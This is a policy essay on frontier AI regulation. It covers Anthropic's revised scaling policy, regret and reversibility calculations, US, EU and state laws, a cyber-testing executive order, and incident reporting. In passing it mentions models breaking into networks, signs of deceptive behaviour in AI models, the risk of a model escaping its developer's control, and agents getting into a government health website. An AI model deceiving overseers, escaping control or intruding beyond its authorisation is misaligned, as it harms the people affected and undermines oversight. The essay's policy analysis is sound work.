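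Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped the general pledge. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights against most state attackers is now only a recommendation. Anthropic still promises to delay a model if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. But both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Neither promise covers a model that could help experts create a new biological weapon but couldn't speed up AI research that much.

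Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change: the evidence about its models' abilities was ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. It also argues that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the rewrite. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protection ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or slowing it almost as much. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" within the company to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable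 judgements.

That pressure can delay a trigger. The company that stood to lose from the pause also decided whether its models had reached the threshold. Anthropic never broke the pledge, because it rewrote the policy before the pledge applied. But outsiders can't plan around a promise that a company withdraws when keeping it looks likely to be very expensive.

Smaller changes had already made the policy easier to satisfy. By its own account, Anthropic once finished its tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger safeguards, it stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Each change may have been reasonable, but a company that tests half as often is also more likely to trigger its safeguards late.

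Commenters on Karnofsky's post objected that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. One recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky replied that his earlier articles had discussed escape clauses and had presented voluntary policies as a route to regulation. His 2024 article did both, but that doesn't help people who relied on what the employees told them. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

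Anthropic's pledge did change what the company built. Karnofsky credits it with filters against chemical and biological misuse that are harder to get around than those the company would otherwise have made. He concludes that targets work when they are ambitious but achievable. The non-binding goals that replaced the pledge fit this pattern. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one of them, an internal red-teaming system meant to match all its outside bug hunters combined, almost three months early. However, Anthropic sets these goals and judges its own progress.

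Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They worry that other companies will copy its weaker commitments without the new risk reports it introduced alongside them.

In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that the company will review the delay in January and extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so a pause need not frighten investors.

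Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can pause without having promised to, but six weeks is short. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay, so it can end it when it likes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he wants the industry to slow down, but he still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable.

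A planner should therefore treat a voluntary pledge as a trigger that may fail. In the invented example, suppose a company has an even chance of keeping its pledge when progress is fast. The staged policy then produces a loss of 70 half the time and 120 the other half, for an average of 95. At that average, its largest regret is no longer smaller than that of full restriction.

### Which measures depend on speed

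A government can introduce some measures now, prepare others, and impose the most burdensome only if progress is fast.

| When to act | Measures | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At any speed | Software repairs, offline backups, payment checks, screening of DNA orders, model testing, incident reporting | They stop attackers who don't use AI too, or they show how fast AI is improving |
| Prepare now, use at a trigger | Precise classifiers, vetting systems, legal powers to delay a release, emergency plans | They take months or years to build but burden few people until someone switches them on |
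| Only if progress is fast | Blocking whole subjects for the public, banning open release of all advanced models, halting training | They burden nearly everyone immediately |

A measure belongs in the first row if it would pay for itself even under slow progress. For example, if offline backups cost hospitals $2 million a year and save them $3 million from ordinary ransom gangs, they are justified without an AI forecast. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls such spending "no regret" investment. It also finds that governments have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives.

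Rehearsing a crisis is one of the least demanding forms of preparation. Rich Girven describes 52 two-hour exercises on crises caused by very advanced AI, which took more than 1,400 hours of participants' time in all. Each exercise therefore occupied about 13 people for one morning, so a ministry loses very little if it turns out not to have needed one.

Governments are most likely to fall short on the second row, because preparation competes for money with problems that people can already see. Think Tank Weekly's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises a RAND report that recommends technical expertise, testing capacity and monitoring, with different responses tied to observable triggers. According to the summary, experts still disagree about the pace of progress even when they have the same information. More discussion is therefore unlikely to resolve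 the disagreement before a government has to start preparing.

The entries in each row also depend on the threat. A temporary block on biology questions can be worth its drawbacks when a similar block to prevent everyday fraud would not be.

### Errors that can be reversed

The regret table treats all costs alike, although a government can repeal a needless rule but can't recall released or stolen weights.

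An invented example shows how much this matters. Publishing a model's weights would bring $10 million in benefits if the model is safe, but there is a 20% chance that it is dangerous and would cause $100 million of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of

0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $100 million = −$12 million

The developer could instead test for six months and publish only if the model proved safe, but the delay would reduce the benefits to $7 million. If the test is reliable, the expected value is 0.8 × $7 million, or $5.6 million, so testing first is clearly better.

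Suppose the developer offers the same model as a service and can withdraw it after $5 million of harm. Releasing it immediately is then worth 0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $5 million, or $7 million. This is more than the $5.6 million from testing first, so the ability to withdraw the model changes the recommendation from testing first to releasing immediately.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it. If the six months of tests can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, the developer loses time and still faces the same decision. The laboratory trial in biology, which was too small to settle the question, shows that this can happen.

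Restrictions can also cause irreversible harm. A patient may die while a medical model that could have helped is on hold, and a hospital that couldn't use AI to find a security flaw may lose its records to criminals who found it first. A temporary agency that controls who may use AI might also be hard to abolish. These are reasons to set an end date for a restriction, but they don't make a catastrophic release easier to undo.

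When the evidence is evenly balanced, the government should choose the policy whose mistakes it can correct. For a frontier model with uncertain biological abilities, this usually means offering the model as a service first and deciding later whether to release its weights openly.

### The case against restricting early

Some researchers think existential risk from AI is too remote to regulate. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who compared the debate about it to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920." Engineers in 1920 couldn't have written useful rules for an engine that nobody had built, and rules written now for future AI systems may be misdirected for the same reason.

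The post replies that technology can advance suddenly, so a framework has to exist before the breakthrough. The comparison also no longer fits misuse well. Testers have watched models break into a hardened company network, so the dangerous ability already exists in cybersecurity. LeCun's objection remains reasonable for abilities that no model has shown, and a government can prepare for those without restricting anyone.

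Karnofsky raises the more practical objection that employees may satisfy a rule's wording and ignore its purpose if it is very burdensome and adds little safety. Such a rule may also turn people against safety rules in general. Early rules can also commit a company's best staff to the wrong task. He suspects that Anthropic's emphasis on protecting model weights led it to neglect more ordinary security work.

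Badly designed early rules can cause a backlash. This is a good argument against detailed rules for distant risks, but a much weaker one against simple measures such as testing before release. Waiting can also cause a backlash, because a government that waits for a disaster may have to legislate within weeks, under pressure to restrict almost everything.

The competitive objection is that a country or company that restricts itself only gives the lead to a less careful competitor. The strength of this objection depends on how close the competitors are. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, a one-month delay gives up little of the lead, but a two-year delay would stop protecting anyone long before it ended. The objection is therefore a reason to avoid long restrictions by a single developer or country and to prefer rules that cover all of them.

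### Waiting for evidence of harm

A demand for more evidence can delay a decision indefinitely. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that industries have used such demands to delay action before, for example on tobacco and fossil fuels. They want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to study and report on risks.

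In AI, government action can be delayed even when no one acts in bad faith. As Anthropic found in biology, quick tests can't show whether the risk is low or high, and slower studies lag behind the newest models. If the government acts only on proof of danger, it may never act, because the proof will always concern an older model.

The same ambiguity could justify restricting a model forever. If a developer must prove that its model is safe, and no test can prove it, the model stays restricted even if it is harmless. The outcome depends on who has the burden of proof, so the government should assign that burden according to the possible harm. The developer should have to show that its safeguards against help with pandemic pathogens are adequate, while the government should have to show that restricting help with scam emails would reduce losses.

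There are also honest reasons to ask for more evidence, because old triggers can be wrong. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that companies act on the promises they would have made in 2020, and argues that signs of deceptive behaviour in AI models would already have triggered a pause. In 2024, however, Anthropic downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently, after concluding that the abilities it had described didn't call for stronger safeguards. Following the original rule would have burdened the company for little benefit.

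Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends that companies release risk policies early and improve them through use, as they do with their products. This avoids waiting for perfect evidence, but each revision also gives a company an opportunity to weaken or remove rules that have become inconvenient. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule for that reason or because it learned something.

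Someone who wants to wait for more evidence should be able to say which result would change their mind, who will pay for the study and when it will be finished. They should also say what the government will do if the result is unclear, as it was in the biology trial. Those answers would make up most of an if-then commitment. If no result would change their mind, the government has no reason to wait for another study.

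## Writing the rules and keeping them current

If a law requires developers to "take reasonable steps against misuse", a company can't tell whether next month's release would be legal. A court might not decide until two years later, when it would be far too late to recall the weights. To turn a policy into a legal duty, legislators have to answer six questions in advance.

### What a rule has to specify

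| Question | Answer in an invented rule on cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Anyone who offers the public a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or publishes its weights |
| Which test, with what budget? | 72 runs on the regulator's current cyber range, with 100 million tokens per run and safeguards switched off |
| Who judges the result? | An assessor chosen by the regulator and paid from a levy on all developers |
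| What follows, and how soon? | Unless all 72 runs fail, only vetted users get the model's full cyber abilities, from the day of release |
| Who may grant exceptions? | The head of the regulator, in writing, for at most 30 days |
| When do officials review it? | Every six months, and whenever a model completes the range in more than half its runs |

Leaving out any of these answers gives somebody a way around the rule. If the rule doesn't state a testing budget, a developer can test with only 10 million tokens per run and get a much lower score. If it doesn't set a deadline, officials can argue about the result while the public uses the model. A hospital under attack may be unable to get access to a strong model to defend itself with if nobody is allowed to grant exceptions, but companies will look for a friendly official if every official is allowed to.

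Exempting developers with little revenue spares start-ups the paperwork, but a start-up can publish weights as dangerous as a large company's. The invented rule therefore uses training compute to decide who must test, and the test result to decide who must add safeguards. It would still miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, so the regulator should also be able to require testing for a model below the compute limit.

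### Laws in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act is binding. Developers can follow its voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the act's duties for general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on developers with revenue over $500 million | Large developers, defined much as in California |
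| Choice of tests | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| First judge of the result | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Strongest response | The European Commission can fine the developer and require it to withdraw the model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

None of the three laws specifies a test, a token budget or a pass mark. The code, as the Future of Life Institute quotes it, tells developers to take measures that keep systemic risks "acceptable", but they write their own criteria for what that means. The Commission can disagree with those criteria, and its fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

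California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that promises little has little to violate. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026.

According to Tam, in *United States*, Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits from 2028, while California's law has applied since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027. An audit can show whether a company kept its promises, but an auditor can judge whether those promises were strong enough only if the law contains a standard to measure them against.

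### Executive Order 14409

The American federal government has gone furthest in defining a test, but it has kept the test secret and made participation voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark for models' cyber abilities within 60 days.
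2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developers choose those partners together, partly to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order expressly forbids using this procedure to require licences for new models. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which could help with the backlog that slowed Project Glasswing.

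Thirty days is long enough to test a model on a cyber range but too short for an uplift trial with people. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so testers with enough computers could finish 72 runs in a day or two and spend the rest of the month reading the logs. The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

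*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agencies completed the framework by its August deadline. The White House still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The sharpest criticism, made by Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while cleared federal agencies keep the final decision. She also wants the standards institute NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because companies that the government turns down currently can't tell why.

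These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, which is an advantage over commercial testers. But they work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws. An assessor outside the defence establishment would be better placed to notice if that work influenced the NSA's judgement of a model that finds such flaws.

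### What to keep secret

Some secrecy is necessary. If the tasks leak into training data, the scores become meaningless. Criminals could also use the record of a successful attack to repeat it.

But it is hard to hold anyone to a secret threshold. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government may be able to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. If officials raised the threshold from a 20% success rate to 60% a week before a favoured company's release, its competitors, Congress and the public might never find out. A developer that doesn't know the threshold also can't set an alert threshold below it, so it may start preparing too late.

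The government could keep the tasks and attack methods secret and publish nearly everything else: the ability it measures, the number of runs, the token budget, how many models it has assessed and designated, and how many exceptions it has granted. If the pass mark also has to stay secret, officials could deposit a dated copy with the Government Accountability Office. Auditors with security clearance could later check that nobody had changed it to suit a particular company.

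An international appeal launched in Paris on 9 November 2026 takes a similar approach. It would put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public directory, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the seven companies taking part. The French announcement includes no timetable or penalties, so a company could support the appeal and still publish very little.

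### The June directive against Anthropic

In the same month as the executive order, the US government issued a directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive blocked foreign access to Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide, including for Americans. Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5 with an additional classifier against cyber misuse.

The voluntary procedure in the executive order gave the government no power to block a model. Its classified threshold wasn't due until August either, so Anthropic had no agreed limit to stay below. Rules written in advance would have settled several questions that are hard to answer in a hurry:

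- what evidence justifies an order, such as a test result, a reported way around the safeguards or an actual attack
- whether "foreign" refers to a user's nationality, location or employer
- whether vetted users, such as a foreign hospital repairing its own systems, keep their access
- how long the order lasts without a fresh decision
- which repair ends it, and who tests the repair
- where the company can appeal

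The definition of a foreign user matters because a company can estimate a user's location from an internet address but usually doesn't know the user's nationality. If an order is based on nationality and takes effect immediately, the company may have to switch the model off for everyone to comply. With identity checks already in place and a day's notice, it could remove only the users the order targets.

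Orders issued under an emergency power also have to cover the right models. An order that names Fable 5 would not automatically apply to an updated version under another name, while an order against "all Anthropic models" could shut down a harmless translation service. The order should name an ability, such as building working attacks from known software flaws, and apply to every version that has it.

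### Proposals before the new Congress

As of December 2026, no US federal law required frontier developers to test for misuse or add safeguards. In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies mostly on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. But Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and members of both parties have proposed binding rules.

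The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require the NSA to review covered models before release and after substantial changes. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyber threats. It would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated. The plan behind it covers only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

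Three members of the House have outlined a bipartisan SAFE AI Act. The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have federal agencies publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards at each level. It bases the scale on the categories used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The proposal is unsigned, so readers can't tell from it which legislators or officials would support it. Because of its title, readers may also confuse it with the "safety and security frameworks" that companies write under the EU code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample of those,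 written for an imaginary developer.

| Proposal | Who checks the model | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations, unless the government misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge |
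| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside reviewers | Emergency authority for serious and immediate danger |
| November framework | Federal examiners based inside the companies | Not specified |

The NSA could plausibly miss a review deadline, because developers release models often and it would have to review major changes too. If a release could go ahead once the deadline passed, the agency would have a reason to work quickly, but an overworked agency would approve models by default. If the release had to wait for the review, the agency could block a harmless model by doing nothing. A law could use different defaults for different threats, so that a late review delayed a model with uncertain biological abilities but not an ordinary coding assistant.

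Anthropic's draft would let the government act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Involving a court need not be slow, because a judge can issue a temporary order within days. Proving the risk is the greater difficulty, since even Anthropic couldn't determine from its own tests whether its models had crossed its biological threshold. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would probably make a repeat of the June directive much harder. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that, but requiring the government to show evidence to a judge is reasonable whichever company is involved.

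The proposals also differ on state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act would let states go further than the federal minimum. A coalition of advocacy groups asks for the same in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), along with government standards and mandatory independent audits. Keeping the state laws is safer until a federal law has proved effective, because Congress can override them later.

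Trump can veto any of these bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They need 60 senators to end a filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat votes in favour, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The podcaster Rob Wiblin therefore expects early progress to come from measures that both parties already like, possibly including incident reporting. He also expects it to come from funding for the testing centre CAISSI in a spending bill that the president can't easily veto.

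Australia may move faster. Its government announced on 10 November that it would legislate compulsory protections and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement gives no start date and no threshold for which companies the protections would cover, which leaves the first of the six questions open.

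### Changing the details without a new law

Congress can take years to amend a law, but a cyber range can become obsolete on the day its first results appear. The law should therefore contain the parts that rarely change, such as the duty to test, the penalties and the right of appeal. A regulator can keep the test, the budget and the pass mark in a separate technical standard and revise it within weeks.

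The EU already does something similar, since the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act. The Australian plan would require companies to respond to updated standards. In the United States, a House bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence would require its computing threshold to be adjusted every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An annual adjustment may be enough for deciding which models to test, but it is too slow for a capability threshold, because an ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

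Fixed terms can also be too long. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state laws for three years. An end date is better than a permanent override, but in three years models' time horizons would grow about 35-fold if they doubled every seven months, and about 500-fold if they doubled every four. A state that discovered a gap in the first year would have to wait two more years to close it.

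A regulator that can tighten a standard in three weeks can weaken it just as quickly. Publishing each change with its reasons and inviting comments for a short period makes it harder to weaken a standard unnoticed. In an emergency, the regulator could act first, provided the change lapses after 90 days unless it goes through the normal procedure.

Fixed calendar dates guarantee that a review happens even when nobody is paying attention, but some events should trigger extra reviews. Good triggers include a model that completes the current test in more than half its runs, a capability that arrives well before its forecast date, an open-weight model that crosses the threshold, and a serious incident that the rule failed to prevent. Each trigger needs a named official and a deadline, or the review may never start.

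The standard should also specify when safeguards can be relaxed. A broad block on biology questions might end once a more precise classifier stops the same share of dangerous requests in an independent test. A restriction on a cyber ability might end once open-weight models have had that ability for six months, because by then the restriction mainly inconveniences defenders.

Relaxing a safeguard should take more evidence than keeping it. Suppose a model is above the threshold, but each test has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing it. A developer that retests every month has a 72% chance of at least one wrong pass within a year (1 − 0.9¹²). If the rule requires two passes in a row, the chance of wrongly relaxing the safeguard that year is about 10%. The calculation assumes the errors are independent, so the second test should use different tasks and, ideally, different testers.

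### Incident reports and outside assessors

Regulators often learn from incidents what to change. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Fifteen days is too long for most cyber incidents, since a model as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a network like Zero Energy more than 20 times in that time. A short warning within a day, followed by a full report two weeks later, would work better because other companies may have the same fault.

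Near misses matter too, since they reveal faults before anyone gets hurt. After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, a government review recommended exploring protections for people and companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Such protection has worked in aviation. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA have usually avoided a penalty. AI companies could get similar treatment for prompt, honest reports and face heavier fines for concealment.

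American officials are still deciding whether to make incident reporting compulsory. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its charter proposes examining whether the law should require them to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The task force's report is due around mid-February 2027.

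Company reports still depend on what the companies notice and admit, so regulators also need people who can inspect the companies directly. Amodei wants Congress to require independent auditors with "employee-like access", as The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports. The November framework would go further by stationing federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models. Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, objects that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Those organisations could still examine a company's classifiers and account monitoring, since much of that work requires no secret intelligence.

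Examiners need both access and the power to require repairs. The framework is partly modeled on bank supervision, and the Federal Reserve's supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023 but didn't make the bank fix them in time. An examiner who finds a broken safeguard at an AI company should therefore be able to set a deadline for the repair and restrict access to the model if the company misses it. Examiners should also be assigned to a different company every few years, before they become too friendly with the people they inspect.

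### Rehearsing the emergency plan

Wiblin recommends drafting legislation before the next shocking incident, while there is time to think. He expects that after a severe incident, voters and politicians may want to punish AI companies, and that many legislators will know little about AI. A finished draft makes them less likely to pass a hastily written bill.

An emergency plan also has to work at any hour, so it should name the official who can order a restriction, that official's deputy, a contact at each developer who can carry out the order, and the people who will warn hospitals and banks. Each developer should be able to switch off one dangerous ability without shutting down the whole model. The House's new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body and assess the causes of incidents, as Lau and colleagues report, but it can't order a company to do anything.

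The regulator can test the plan with an unannounced drill. It might call a developer on a Sunday and ask it to block public access to a harmless test feature within an hour, while keeping it available to 50 vetted hospitals. If the developer takes nine hours, or cuts off the hospitals too, it can fix the problem before it receives a real order.
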